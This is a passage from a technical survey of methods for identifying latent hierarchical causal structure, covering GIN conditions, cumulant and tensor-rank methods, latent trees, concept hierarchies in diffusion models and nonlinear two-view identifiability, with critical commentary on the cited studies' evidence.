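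Yu and Honorio (2026), in *Provable Guarantees and Efficient Learning of Structural Equation Models with Latent Confounders*, give a newer bound that allows several paths between variables, but it applies to recovering the arrows between observed variables when latent variables also affect them. With $p$ observed variables, $r$ latent variables and $s$ such arrows, the required sample size is of order $\max\{s\log p,\ rp\}$, under conditions that keep the effects of the arrows distinguishable from those of the latent variables. In Huang and colleagues' model, no observed variable affects another, so the bound covers none of the arrows in their hierarchies.

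## What non-Gaussian noise adds to linear hierarchies

Covariances identify a linear hierarchy only up to its Markov equivalence class, so they often cannot show which of two traits causes the other. If the noise is not Gaussian, two combinations of answers can be uncorrelated but still dependent. *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Latent Variable Causal Graphs* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2020) uses this difference to find the direction of arrows between latent variables.

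### From recorded causes to latent ones

The idea was first applied to recorded variables. Suppose $Z$ causes $Y$, so that $Y = bZ + e$. Regressing $Y$ on $Z$ leaves the residual $e$, which is independent of $Z$. Regressing $Z$ on $Y$ leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with $Y$ but, like $Y$, contains both $Z$ and $e$. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. If either $Z$ or $e$ is non-Gaussian, the second residual therefore depends on $Y$, which shows that $Z$ is the cause. The independent noise condition holds for $(Z, Y)$ when the residual from regressing $Y$ on $Z$ is independent of $Z$.

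Measurement error breaks this test. Let $L_1$ cause $L_2$ with weight 1, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ measure $L_1$, and let $X_3$ and $X_4$ measure $L_2$:

$$L_2 = L_1 + \eta, \quad X_1 = L_1 + e_1, \quad X_2 = L_1 + e_2, \quad X_3 = L_2 + e_3, \quad X_4 = L_2 + e_4.$$

If $L_1$ and every noise term have variance 1, the regression of $X_3$ on $X_1$ has coefficient $\tfrac12$, and its residual still contains $L_1$ and $e_1$. The residual is therefore dependent on $X_1$, even though $L_1$ causes $L_2$.

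Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by using another measurement to choose the weights. The combination of $X_1$ and $X_3$ that is uncorrelated with $X_2$ is

$$X_3 - X_1 = \eta + e_3 - e_1,$$

which has no term in common with $X_2 = L_1 + e_2$, so the two are independent. The combination that is uncorrelated with $X_4$ is

$$2X_1 - X_3 = L_1 - \eta + 2e_1 - e_3,$$

while $X_4 = L_1 + \eta + e_4$. Both contain $L_1$ and $\eta$, so they are dependent unless $L_1$ and $\eta$ are both Gaussian.

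The dependence is easy to see when $L_1$ and $\eta$ are uniform between $-1$ and $1$. Their sum can be close to 2 only when both are close to 1, and then their difference is close to 0. When the sum is 0, the difference can be anything from $-2$ to 2. The sum and difference are therefore dependent, even though they are uncorrelated. This asymmetry between $X_2$ and $X_4$ shows that $L_1$ comes before $L_2$.

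In general, let $\mathbf Y$ and $\mathbf Z$ be sets of observed variables with mean zero, and let $\omega$ be a nonzero vector of weights such that $\omega^\top \mathbb{E}[\mathbf Y\mathbf Z^\top] = 0$. The pair $(\mathbf Z, \mathbf Y)$ satisfies the generalized independent noise (GIN) condition if $\omega^\top\mathbf Y$ is independent of $\mathbf Z$. In the example, $(\{X_2\}, \{X_1, X_3\})$ satisfies the condition and $(\{X_4\}, \{X_1, X_3\})$ does not.

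The older independent noise condition is the special case of GIN where $\mathbf Y$ consists of a single variable $Y$ together with all of $\mathbf Z$. Up to scale, the only linear combination of these variables that is uncorrelated with $\mathbf Z$ is the residual from regressing $Y$ on $\mathbf Z$. GIN therefore requires this residual to be independent of $\mathbf Z$, which is the independent noise condition.

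### The side of the bottleneck

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Causal Structure with Latent Variables*, give the graphical meaning of GIN. In a linear non-Gaussian model with rank faithfulness, $(\mathbf Z, \mathbf Y)$ satisfies it exactly when there is a set $S$, smaller than $\mathbf Y$ and no larger than $\mathbf Z$, such that

- no variable in $\mathbf Y$ is an ancestor of a member of $S$, unless that variable is itself in $S$;
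- every trek between $\mathbf Z$ and $\mathbf Y$ has a member of $S$ on its $\mathbf Y$ side, so that $(\emptyset, S)$ t-separates $\mathbf Z$ from $\mathbf Y$;
- the covariance blocks of $S$ with $\mathbf Z$ and of $S$ with $\mathbf Y$ both have rank $|S|$.

For $\mathbf Z = \{X_2\}$ and $\mathbf Y = \{X_1, X_3\}$, the set $\{L_1\}$ meets all three requirements. If $X_4$ replaces $X_2$, a single variable would have to block both $X_3 \leftarrow L_2 \to X_4$ and $X_1 \leftarrow L_1 \to L_2 \to X_4$. No variable does, because $L_1$ is not on the first trek and $L_2$ is on the $X_4$ side of the second, where it does not count as blocking.

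The variables in a bottleneck found from a rank may block treks on either side. GIN requires them all to be on the $\mathbf Y$ side, which is how it provides information about direction. Xie and colleagues also describe two graphs that imply the same ranks but different GIN conditions. One of the graphs has an arrow between two observed variables.

### The theorem for hierarchies

The theorem in the 2024 paper covers linear acyclic models in which all noise terms are independent, continuous and non-Gaussian. No observed variable may cause a latent one, and rank faithfulness must hold. Every latent variable must also belong to some set of $p$ latent variables with at least $2p$ pure children, which may themselves be latent, and at least one further neighbour.

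Under these assumptions, the LaHiCaSl algorithm (latent hierarchical causal structure learning) recovers the graph as the sample grows, including the directions of the arrows between latent sets. It cannot recover the causal order within a set, for example between two traits that affect all the same answers.

The rank-based theory requires $2k+2$ neighbours for an atomic cover of $k$ latent variables, while GIN requires $2k+1$. With GIN, a trait with a latent parent therefore needs two answers instead of three, and plasticity would need three traits below it instead of four.

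The 2020 paper required every latent set to have $2p$ observed pure children, which excludes hierarchies. *Identification of Linear Non-Gaussian Latent Hierarchical Structure* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) allowed latent children and effects between siblings, but the variables in a cluster could share only one latent parent. The 2024 version of the theory allows them to share several.

### From answers to the top of the graph

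A small graph shows how LaHiCaSl works. A top variable $T$ has four latent children, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, each with two answers, and $C$ also affects $D$.

1. The algorithm tests pairs of answers against all the rest. The pair $\{a_1, a_2\}$ satisfies GIN because $A$ separates it from the other six answers. The other three pairs that measure a single trait pass for the same reason. Mixed pairs such as $\{a_1, b_1\}$ fail, since two latent variables connect them to the rest. Each successful pair receives a latent parent.
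2. The algorithm replaces the answers with $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ and repeats the search. As in the rank-based method, observed descendants represent the latent variables in each test. $\{A, B\}$ and $\{C, D\}$ pass, because $T$ separates each pair from the other. Mixed pairs such as $\{A, C\}$ fail because of the arrow from $C$ to $D$.
3. To find out whether the two pairs share a parent, the algorithm tests $\{A, C\}$ against $B$ alone, leaving out $D$, and makes the corresponding tests for the other mixed pairs. They all pass, so it merges the clusters under one parent, $T$. Only $T$ is left, and the search for latent variables ends.
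4. The algorithm now directs the arrow between $C$ and $D$. Their common parent would disturb the two-trait test, so it adds a descendant of $T$ to each side. The pair $(\{c_2, a_1\}, \{c_1, d_1, b_1\})$ satisfies GIN, because $C$ and $T$ block every trek on the required side. With $d_2$ in place of $c_2$, three latent variables would be necessary, and the test fails. $C$ therefore comes before $D$.

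If a cluster contains more than two siblings that may affect one another, the algorithm finds the earliest in the causal order, treats it as another known common cause, and repeats the test on the others. It then uses ranks to remove superfluous arrows. For example, if three siblings form a chain, it uses the rank to rule out a direct arrow from the first to the last.

### The cost in data

Xie and colleagues prove that Gaussian data satisfy every GIN condition, because uncorrelated combinations of jointly Gaussian variables are independent. For the same reason, nearly Gaussian data carry little information about causal direction.

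The two-trait example allows a rough estimate of the sample size needed. One way to detect the dependence between $2X_1 - X_3$ and $X_4$ is to correlate their squares. If $L_1$ and all the noise terms are uniform, this correlation is about $-0.07$, and a test at the 5% level needs about 2,000 cases for a 90% chance of detecting it. If each term is instead the sum of six independent uniform variables, rescaled to variance 1, as might happen when several small influences add up, the correlation falls to $-0.01$ and the test needs over 100,000 cases. The ordinary correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.5 in both versions, and about 40 cases are enough to detect it. More sensitive tests of dependence exist, but none has much power when the noise is close to Gaussian.

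LaHiCaSl reduces computation by using ranks instead of GIN when it looks for clusters and $\mathbf Z$ has at least as many variables as the tested subset. For the remaining GIN tests, it measures the dependence between $\omega^\top\mathbf Y$ and each member of $\mathbf Z$ separately and combines the p-values by Fisher's method. Separate tests are sufficient in theory because, by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, if $\omega^\top\mathbf Y$ is independent of a member of $\mathbf Z$, the two share no non-Gaussian terms. However, Fisher's method assumes independent p-values, and these are usually dependent because the members of $\mathbf Z$ share causes, so the combined p-value is only approximate.

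Some noise terms can be Gaussian. In *Some General Identification Results for Linear Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure*, Chen, Xie and colleagues first use covariances to find the Markov equivalence class and then use GIN to direct the remaining arrows. The second step works if, in every pair of adjacent latent variables, at least one has non-Gaussian noise. In the example, a non-Gaussian $\eta$ is enough to identify the direction even if $L_1$ is Gaussian.

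If nearly everyone agrees with a questionnaire statement, the answers pile up at the end of the scale even when the trait is Gaussian. An independence test may then detect the effect of the scale rather than the causal order of the traits.

### Simulations and three real data sets

Xie and colleagues tested LaHiCaSl on four simulated hierarchies, with 50 data sets for each graph and sample size. It recovered the whole graph, with every direction correct, in 56% to 86% of runs with 3,000 cases and in 84% to 100% with 10,000. The five other methods never succeeded, but this comparison is not very informative because four of them cannot determine directions between latent variables, and the fifth requires every latent variable to have observed children.

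The noise was also unusually favourable, because it came from squared exponential variables, which have an excess kurtosis of about 85. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and is 0 for a Gaussian and 6 for an exponential variable. The simulations therefore do not show how the method performs on mildly non-Gaussian data.

The largest of the three real data sets contains 32 measurements of 599 teachers, from a study of burnout by Barbara Byrne. Byrne describes the data using eleven factors. LaHiCaSl found ten, because it merged teachers' influence on decisions with support from superiors. Two tetrad-based methods found six each, since they cannot detect factors with only two measurements. LaHiCaSl also placed role conflict, classroom climate and self-esteem before emotional exhaustion, which agrees with Byrne's model.

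The other two data sets have a level with no measurements of its own. One contains nine scores from a multitasking test for each of 202 people, and the other contains 301 schoolchildren's scores on nine mental tests. In both, LaHiCaSl found three latent variables, each with three measurements, below a single general variable, as earlier researchers had proposed.

The evidence for the general variable is weak, however. One common cause can usually reproduce any three covariances among three latent variables, so ranks cannot provide evidence for the general variable. The algorithm therefore relies on GIN tests and adds the variable when they fail to reject independence. Xie and colleagues used a significance level of 0.001 for the multitasking data and 0.01 for the mental tests. With 202 or 301 cases, such tests could easily miss a real dependence.

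### Arrows between answers, and higher-order cumulants

GIN methods can fail when answers to one question affect answers to another. *Causal Discovery for Linear DAGs with Dependent Latent Variables via Higher-order Cumulants* (Cai, Gao and Hara, October 2025) presents a method for this case. A cumulant summarises one aspect of a distribution's shape. For variables with mean zero, the third-order cumulant $c_{ijk}$ is the expected value of $X_iX_jX_k$. Cumulants of order three and above are zero for Gaussian variables, and the cumulants of independent variables add when the variables are summed.

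Suppose $X_i = L + v_i$ and $X_j = \alpha L + v_j$, where $L$ is all that the two have in common. Then $c_{iij} = \alpha\kappa$ and $c_{ijj} = \alpha^2\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the third cumulant of $L$. This gives

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{iij}^2}{c_{ijj}}.$$

In the two-trait example, comparing $X_1$ with either $X_2$ or $X_3$ gives the cumulant of $L_1$. Comparing $X_3$ with $X_1$ gives the same value, but comparing $X_3$ with $X_4$ gives the cumulant of $L_1 + \eta$. Since the values agree for $X_1$ and disagree for $X_3$, $L_1$ comes first. If $X_3$ also affected $X_4$, the two would share the noise of $X_3$ as well as $L_2$. This extra component raises the rank of a matrix of cumulants, so the method can detect the arrow from $X_3$ to $X_4$.

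After finding the earliest latent variable, the method subtracts its effect from the remaining observed variables and looks for the next. The theorem of Cai and colleagues requires every observed variable to have exactly one latent parent, and every latent variable to have at least two children, one of them observed. It also rules out directed paths between observed variables that have different latent parents. The method therefore handles arrows between observed variables with the same latent parent, which the GIN algorithms do not, but it excludes latent variables that have only latent children.

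Cai and colleagues compared the method with the 2020 and 2024 GIN algorithms on six graphs. The table shows how many runs out of 100 produced the correct latent structure. Graphs (a) and (b) each contain one latent variable, and the others contain several.

| Graph | Cumulants, 1,000 cases | Cumulants, 16,000 cases | 2024 GIN algorithm, 1,000 cases | 2024 GIN algorithm, 16,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
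| (a) | 60 | 78 | 59 | 7 |
| (b) | 62 | 93 | 1 | 0 |
| (c) | 76 | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| (d) | 44 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| (e) | 27 | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| (f) | 12 | 76 | 0 | 0 |

The 2020 algorithm did no better. All six graphs violate the assumptions of both GIN algorithms, so the failures do not contradict their theorems. But a user with real data would not know that the assumptions were false. On graph (a), the 2024 algorithm did worse with more data, probably because it got the right answer on smaller samples only by failing to detect the dependence that contradicts a single cluster.

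The cumulant method also needs large samples. Even with the best settings tried, it recovered the complete structure of graph (f) in at most 10 of 100 runs with 100 cases, and at most 19 with 400. Cai and colleagues applied it to six indicators of industrialisation and democracy in 75 countries, where it reproduced a standard model and the GIN algorithms did not. Given the simulation results for small samples, this match is weak evidence that the method works on such data.

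In *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models*, Dai, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) remove the structural assumptions altogether and determine which graphs no method could tell apart. They write each observed variable as a weighted sum of independent noise terms. Non-Gaussian data determine the matrix of weights, up to the order and scale of its columns, if no two columns are proportional. In an acyclic graph, this condition holds if each latent variable has at least two children.

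This matters when plasticity has only two traits below it, because covariances cannot distinguish that model from one with a direct arrow between the traits. With non-Gaussian noise, plasticity adds a third latent noise term that affects the answers for both traits, while the model with the direct arrow has only two such terms. The data can therefore distinguish the models in principle, and GIN's requirement of three neighbours is a limit of the method, not of the data. In practice, though, the whole matrix is difficult to estimate. Cai and colleagues point out that the usual technique, overcomplete independent component analysis, often settles on a local optimum.

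## Hierarchies of discrete concepts

Many concepts have a few distinct states rather than values on a scale. For example, a picture either contains a dog or does not, and a dog belongs to one breed or another. Linear equations suit such variables badly because an effect cannot be proportional to a breed. Theorems for discrete latent variables therefore use probability tables instead of covariances. The oldest of these theorems concern models whose graph is a tree.

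### Latent trees and the missing root

In *Learning Hidden Causes from Empirical Data*, Judea Pearl studied trees of binary variables in which only the leaves are observed. If such a tree generates the data, the dependencies between pairs of leaves uniquely determine its shape.

The building block is a hidden binary cause of three yes-or-no answers. This model has seven parameters: the probability of the cause, and the probability of "yes" to each question in each of the cause's two states. The joint distribution of the answers also has seven free probabilities, and Pearl solves for the parameters from these. The solution is unique, except that the labels of the cause's two states can be swapped. Some distributions have no solution. If all three correlations are positive, each must be at least the product of the other two, so correlations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 rule out a common binary cause.

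In a larger tree, the paths between any three leaves meet at exactly one hidden variable. The expected value of one binary variable given another is always linear in the other, so correlations multiply along each path, and the tetrad equations determine which leaves to group together. Pearl assumes that every hidden variable has at least three neighbours, that linked variables are dependent, and that the correlations are known exactly.

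Nevin Zhang (2004), in *Hierarchical Latent Class Models for Cluster Analysis*, allowed variables to have any number of states. Zhang wanted to fix a defect of latent class analysis, which sorts people into classes and assumes that their answers are independent within each class. When two questions overlap in content, their answers remain dependent within a class, and the analysis may add spurious classes to account for the dependence. Zhang's models can instead include another latent variable above the two questions.

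Latent variables with more states allow more ways to describe the same data. Zhang (2002) calls a model parsimonious if no other model gives the same distribution with fewer parameters. If the true model is parsimonious, then given enough data it has a better penalised likelihood score than any model not equivalent to it. In a parsimonious model, a latent variable can have at most as many states as the product of its neighbours' state counts divided by the largest of those counts, so one with three binary neighbours has at most four states.

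As in the linear Gaussian case, the data cannot locate the root. Take a tree with plasticity at the top and extraversion below it. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{plasticity})\,P(\text{extraversion}\mid\text{plasticity}) = P(\text{extraversion})\,P(\text{plasticity}\mid\text{extraversion}),$$

so we can reverse the arrow between them without changing the distribution or the number of parameters. Repeating the step moves the root to any latent variable in the tree. Zhang calls this root walking, and proposes to choose the root from background knowledge and the purpose of the analysis. Mourad, Sinoquet and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey on Latent Tree Models and Applications*, report that researchers dropped the name "hierarchical latent class model" for "latent tree model" because the model does not inherently reveal a hierarchy.

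### The rank of a probability table

For graphs more general than trees, the rank of the joint probability table serves as the discrete counterpart to the rank of a covariance block.

Suppose a trait has two equally common states, and each of two questions allows the answers "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". People in the low state give these answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and people in the high state with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The answers are independent given the trait, so their joint table is

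$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.3\\0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0.3\\0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.185&0.105&0.060\\0.105&0.090&0.105\\0.060&0.105&0.185\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each term on the left has rank 1, so the sum has rank at most 2. Its rank is exactly 2, and the middle row is three sevenths of the sum of the other two. Independent answers would give rank 1, and an arbitrary dependence would usually give rank 3. The rank therefore equals the number of states of the variable that separates the questions. It does not depend on how the answers are numbered, since renumbering them only reorders the rows and columns.

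The number of joint states of several discrete latent variables is the product of their individual numbers of states. Two binary latent variables that separate two groups of measurements therefore have four joint states and contribute 4 to the rank of the groups' joint probability table. In a linear model, two latent variables separating the groups contribute only 2 to the rank of the covariance block between them.

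The table's rank can be lower than the number of states. For example, if the trait has a third, medium state in which the answers have probabilities 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, halfway between those of the other two states, the table still has rank 2. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discrete Latent Variable Structures with Tensor Rank Conditions*, exclude such cases with a full-rank assumption, which requires that no state's probabilities be a weighted combination of those of the other states.

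### What tensor rank adds

A joint table of answers to two questions cannot show whether the questions share a trait. If extraversion and openness are correlated and each has two states, the table for two extraversion questions has rank 2. The table for one extraversion question and one openness question also has rank 2, because those two answers are independent given extraversion as well.

Chen and colleagues use tables with three or more dimensions, known as tensors. A tensor has rank 1 if every entry is a product of one number per variable, and in general its rank is the smallest number of rank-1 tensors that add up to it. They prove that, under the Markov, faithfulness and full-rank assumptions, the rank of a joint probability tensor equals the smallest number of joint states of any set of variables that d-separates every pair of variables in the tensor.

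For three extraversion items and one openness item, extraversion separates all the pairs, and the tensor has rank 2. For two items of each kind, neither trait separates all the pairs, and the rank is higher. Three items therefore form a cluster if their tensor with every possible fourth item has a rank equal to the number of latent states. Tetrad methods use the same logic for pure triples.

An ordinary matrix with pairs of answers as rows and columns would also show the two-and-two split, but not dependence within a pair. If $x_1$ directly influences $x_2$, the matrix with $(x_1, x_2)$ as rows and $(x_3, x_4)$ as columns still has rank 2, because extraversion separates the two sides. The tensor of all four has a higher rank, because extraversion does not separate $x_1$ from $x_2$.

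The identifiability theorem assumes that no observed variable influences another, that each latent variable has three pure observed children, and that each observed variable has more states than any latent one. The latent variables may then form any acyclic graph, which the method recovers up to its Markov equivalence class. To test whether two latent variables are independent given a third, the method takes one child of each of the two and two children of the third, and checks whether the rank of their joint probability tensor equals the number of states of the third.

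In the simulations, each latent variable had three states and each observed variable had four. The table gives average error rates over ten data sets for the hardest graph, which has four latent variables, each with three observed children.

| Cases | Latent variables missed | Observed variables misplaced | Latent edges missed | False latent edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25% | 12% | 22% | 40% |
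| 10,000 | 17% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| 50,000 | 8% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

With 50,000 cases, a latent-tree method missed half the latent variables in this graph. BuildPureClusters missed at least 83% in every setting, probably because it treats category codes as numbers. The tensor method's assumptions held throughout, but it still needed tens of thousands of cases.

Chen and colleagues also report that the method recovered the accepted structure in two real surveys. One survey has 204 respondents, and the method estimated four states per latent variable. With four states, the theorem requires at least five answer categories, so a four-way table has at least 625 cells, about three for every respondent. The method's test of fit is unreliable when most cells are empty, so its success on this survey is weak evidence.

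In all of these graphs, every latent variable has at least one observed child. Chen and colleagues sketch an extension to graphs in which every latent variable has three pure children, latent or observed, and one further neighbour, but they leave the algorithm to future work.

### Layers of binary variables

*Bayesian Pyramids* (Gu and Dunson, 2021) studies a true hierarchy. It has a single discrete variable at the top, a growing number of latent variables in each layer below, and the observed discrete variables at the bottom. Arrows run only from each layer to the one directly below, and a binary matrix for each pair of adjacent layers records which arrows exist. The model avoids the missing root by assuming the direction of every arrow.

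The theory in *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) requires a rigid graph. It assumes that the latent variables in the layers are binary and that each has at least three pure children. It excludes a graph in which a dog's breed affects both its head and, directly, the shape of its ears, because the arrow from breed to ear shape would skip a layer.

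### Discrete concepts behind continuous data

Images pose a harder problem, because their pixels are continuous and nobody has tabulated the concepts. Kong and colleagues write an image as

$$x = g(d, c),$$

where $d$ is a list of discrete low-level concepts, such as eye shape and nose shape, and $c$ contains continuous attributes, such as lighting and camera angle. Higher-level discrete concepts $z$, such as breed, affect the image only through $d$. The aim is to recover each variable in $d$, the parts of the image it affects, and the graph above it. The theory does not recover $c$.

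The first step is to recover the joint state of the discrete concepts $d$. If $d$ is fixed while the other factors, such as lighting and angle, vary, the resulting images form a surface in the space of all images. Each joint state of $d$ has its own surface. If $g$ is invertible, no two of these surfaces intersect, because an image on both would correspond to two different joint states of $d$.

A one-dimensional case shows why this is enough. Let $c$ range from 0 to 1, let $d$ be 0 or 1, and let $x = c + 2d$. The data fill the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. Any other model that fits must also assign one state to each interval. A single state cannot cover both intervals, because a continuous function maps a connected range to a connected set. Two states cannot divide one interval, because two disjoint closed sets cannot combine to form an interval. If instead $x = c + d/2$, the intervals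 overlap, and the value 0.75 could come from either state.

Kong and colleagues argue that images have enough dimensions to keep the surfaces apart, since a picture of a dog shows its breed, shape and colour, as well as the lighting. But exact invertibility is a strong assumption. A photo of a dog from behind does not show its eye shape, so two states of $d$ that differ only in eye shape can produce the same picture.

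### Separating the variables

Assigning a joint state to each image determines the number of states, their probabilities, and the distribution of images in each state. These are the inputs to Kivva and colleagues' 2021 theorem, which the second part of the argument uses to split the joint state into separate variables.

Suppose eye shape and nose shape have two states each. Eye shape affects image patches 1 and 2, and nose shape affects patches 2 and 3. Patches 1 and 3 then have two distinct distributions each, and patch 2 has four. If there were instead a single four-state variable, and every change in its state altered all the patches, each patch would have four. The patches can also be used to label the joint states, because states that give patch 1 the same distribution have the same eye shape, and states that give patch 3 the same distribution have the same nose shape.

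Now suppose nose shape affects only patch 2, so the patches it affects are a subset of those eye shape affects. We can still infer eye shape from patch 1, and patch 2 distinguishes two nose shapes for each eye shape. But the data don't determine which nose shape on a round-eyed dog corresponds to which on a narrow-eyed one. If we swap the two nose labels only for narrow-eyed dogs, we get a different variable that fits the data equally well.

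The conditions for recovering every variable in $d$ singly, up to relabelling, are therefore these:

- Every combination of latent states has positive probability, and a change in a variable's parents always changes its distribution. This is non-degeneracy, which conflicts with "is a" hierarchies, since no poodle is a non-dog.
- As in Kivva and colleagues' theorem, there are no twins, here meaning latent variables with the same neighbours, and no latent variable can be split further (maximality).
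- The function $g$ is invertible. For fixed $d$ it is continuous in both directions, and $c$ has a closed, connected range.
- No variable in $d$ affects only a subset of the observed variables that another one affects.

The last condition is weaker than requiring a pure observed child for each concept. In the example, it would still hold if a third concept affected patches 1 and 3, even though no patch would then reflect only one concept.

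### The upper levels

The recovered variables $d$ serve as the observed data in the search for the levels above them. Kong and colleagues reuse RLCD, the rank-based search for linear models, but test the ranks of probability tables. The search treats each latent state as a separate linear variable, then merges the states that belong to the same latent variable.

The graph conditions carry over, but count states instead of variables. A latent variable with $k$ states needs pure children with at least $k+1$ joint states, and other neighbours that also have at least $k+1$ joint states. RLCD's restrictions on triangles and common effects also apply, with the restriction on common effects stated in terms of states. Together with faithfulness, these conditions identify the graph up to its Markov equivalence class, after merging redundant levels.

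Counting states can make a top level easier to find. Plasticity needs four neighbours in the linear theory, but if it has two states and extraversion and openness have three each, those two traits are enough to detect it. The $3 \times 3$ table worked out above could be their joint distribution, and its rank of 2 would reveal the two-state variable between them. If plasticity were continuous, the table would generally have full rank and plasticity would go undetected.

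A theorem on non-negative rank connects tables to graphs. The non-negative rank of a table is the smallest number of non-negative rank-1 tables that add up to it. Kong and colleagues state that this rank equals the number of joint states of the smallest set that t-separates two groups of variables. As stated, the theorem is too strong in two ways.

The theorem fails for the medium state in the earlier example, because faithfulness and non-degeneracy do not exclude a state whose probabilities lie halfway between those of two other states. The theorem requires something like Chen and colleagues' full-rank assumption.

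The rank theorem also fails in the example of study reminders and payments if all the variables are binary. Study hours t-separate the two random assignments from hours and the exam mark, so under the theorem the table should have rank 2. But unrecorded motivation affects both hours and the mark, so the table usually has rank 3. The proof relies on d-separation, and hours do not d-separate the assignments from the mark. The ban on triangles happens to exclude this graph from the final result, but the search still depends on a rank theorem that does not hold in general.

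### Results on simulated data

Kong and colleagues tested the whole procedure on nine graphs, using data from Gaussian mixtures with one component for each joint state of $d$. They truncated each Gaussian to keep the components apart, as invertibility requires. In a second test, on seven other graphs, they supplied $d$ directly and tested only the search for the upper levels. They scored the results by F1 for recovered edges.

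| Test | Kong and colleagues | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Nine graphs, from continuous data | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.63 to 0.69 (Kivva and colleagues) |
| Seven graphs, with $d$ given | 0.73 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.63 (RLCD with covariances) |

The first comparison method cannot find higher-level variables, so its lower scores were inevitable. In the second test, scores were 0.75 or less on three of the seven graphs. Only two of the seven violate the theorem's conditions, so at least one low score came from a graph that meets them.

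All the latent variables were binary, and the program used this fact when it grouped states into variables. The experiments therefore support a companion theorem for latent variables with equal numbers of states, but do not test the more general case. The program also computed ordinary ranks instead of non-negative ranks, because non-negative ranks take a lot of computation.

### Diffusion models as a hierarchy

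Latent diffusion models generate images by starting from noise in a compressed representation and removing it step by step. Kong and colleagues propose that the steps correspond to levels of concepts. Heavy noise destroys details such as the texture of sand but leaves the beach recognisable, so a network that restores very noisy images has to work with high-level concepts. They state that their conditions do not guarantee that diffusion training recovers the hierarchy, and that such a guarantee would require further nontrivial assumptions.

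Stable Diffusion 1.4 was tested for evidence of a concept hierarchy, using 50 steps per image. In one experiment, the text prompt was changed partway through. Adding "dog" to a prompt about a tree put a dog in the picture at step 0, but not at step 5 or 15. Adding "wide eyes" worked at both step 0 and step 5, so "dog" was placed above "eyes" in the hierarchy.

To find the links, they changed one concept in the prompt and looked for changes in the others. Replacing "a dog" with "a big dog" changed the eyes but not the tree's branches, so they inferred a causal link from dog to eyes. They drew a graph of six concepts this way, with eyes and ears below dog, and branch and leaf below tree.

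They also altered the network's internal representation directly. Changes at the first step affected breed, species or gender, while changes two fifths of the way through affected a dog's collar, a cat's eyes or the pattern on a shirt.

These results fit the proposed hierarchy, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the timing reflects a feature's size instead of its level of abstraction. A dog takes up much more of the picture than an eye, and diffusion models settle the broad layout before the details. A better test would compare a general and a specific concept that occupy the same area, such as "dog" and "poodle". The test for links has a similar weakness, because making a dog bigger changes the pixels around its eyes whether or not the model represents a causal connection between them.

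## Nonlinear hierarchies recovered from what two views share

The theorems so far require either linear equations or latent variables with finitely many states. In *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models*, Kong and colleagues require neither. Their variables are continuous and may be vectors, and the equations only have to be differentiable. They recover the latent variables as well as the graph. To get these results, they assume that the observed variables together determine every latent variable and every noise term exactly.

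### The basis model

The theory starts from a small model with two groups of observed variables, called views:

$$v_1 = g_1(z, s_1), \qquad v_2 = g_2(z, s_2).$$

If the views are two photographs of one object, $z$ describes the object, while $s_1$ and $s_2$ describe each photograph's lighting and camera angle. The private part $s_1$ must be independent of $z$ and $s_2$, but $s_2$ may depend on $z$.

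To recover $z$, we train a second model of the same form, with its own $\hat z$, $\hat s_1$, $\hat s_2$, $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$, until it reproduces the joint distribution of the two views. Kong and colleagues prove that $\hat z$ is then an invertible function of $z$ and does not depend on the private parts.

The proof translates between the two models. Since both are invertible, each true state $(z, s_1, s_2)$ corresponds to exactly one estimated state $(\hat z, \hat s_1, \hat s_2)$. Suppose that changing $\hat s_1$ alone changed $z$. In the estimated model $\hat s_1$ has no effect on $v_2$, so $v_2$ would have to stay the same even though $z$ affects it. By the chain rule,

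$$\frac{\partial g_2}{\partial z}\frac{\partial z}{\partial \hat s_1} + \frac{\partial g_2}{\partial s_2}\frac{\partial s_2}{\partial \hat s_1} = 0.$$

The change in $z$ would therefore have to cancel against a change in $s_2$ or among the coordinates of $z$. If no such cancellation is possible, $z$ does not depend on $\hat s_1$. By the same argument with the views exchanged, $z$ does not depend on $\hat s_2$ either. So $z$ is a function of $\hat z$ alone, and this function is invertible because $z$ and $\hat z$ have the same number of coordinates.

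### Joint and separate invertibility

Earlier work on such models assumed that each view by itself determines $z$ and its own private part. This rules out cancellation, because any change in $z$ or $s_2$ would change $v_2$. Kong and colleagues require only that the two views together determine $z$ and both private parts.

For example, let $v_1$ reflect only the positive part of a coordinate of $z$, and $v_2$ only the negative part. If the coordinate is 2, the views reflect 2 and 0, and if it is $-3$, they reflect 0 and $-3$. The two views together determine the coordinate, though neither does alone. Hierarchies need this weaker requirement because the first view will be a single observed variable, which rarely contains everything about its parents.

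Two further conditions make up for the weaker requirement. Edge connectivity requires every coordinate of $z$ to affect both views, since a coordinate that affected only one would belong to that view's private part. Subspace span has to rule out the cancellations.

### What "subspace span" requires

If $y$ is one coordinate of an observed variable, its partial derivatives with respect to the latent coordinates that affect it form a vector. As the latent state varies, the values of this vector must span the whole space of those latent coordinates.

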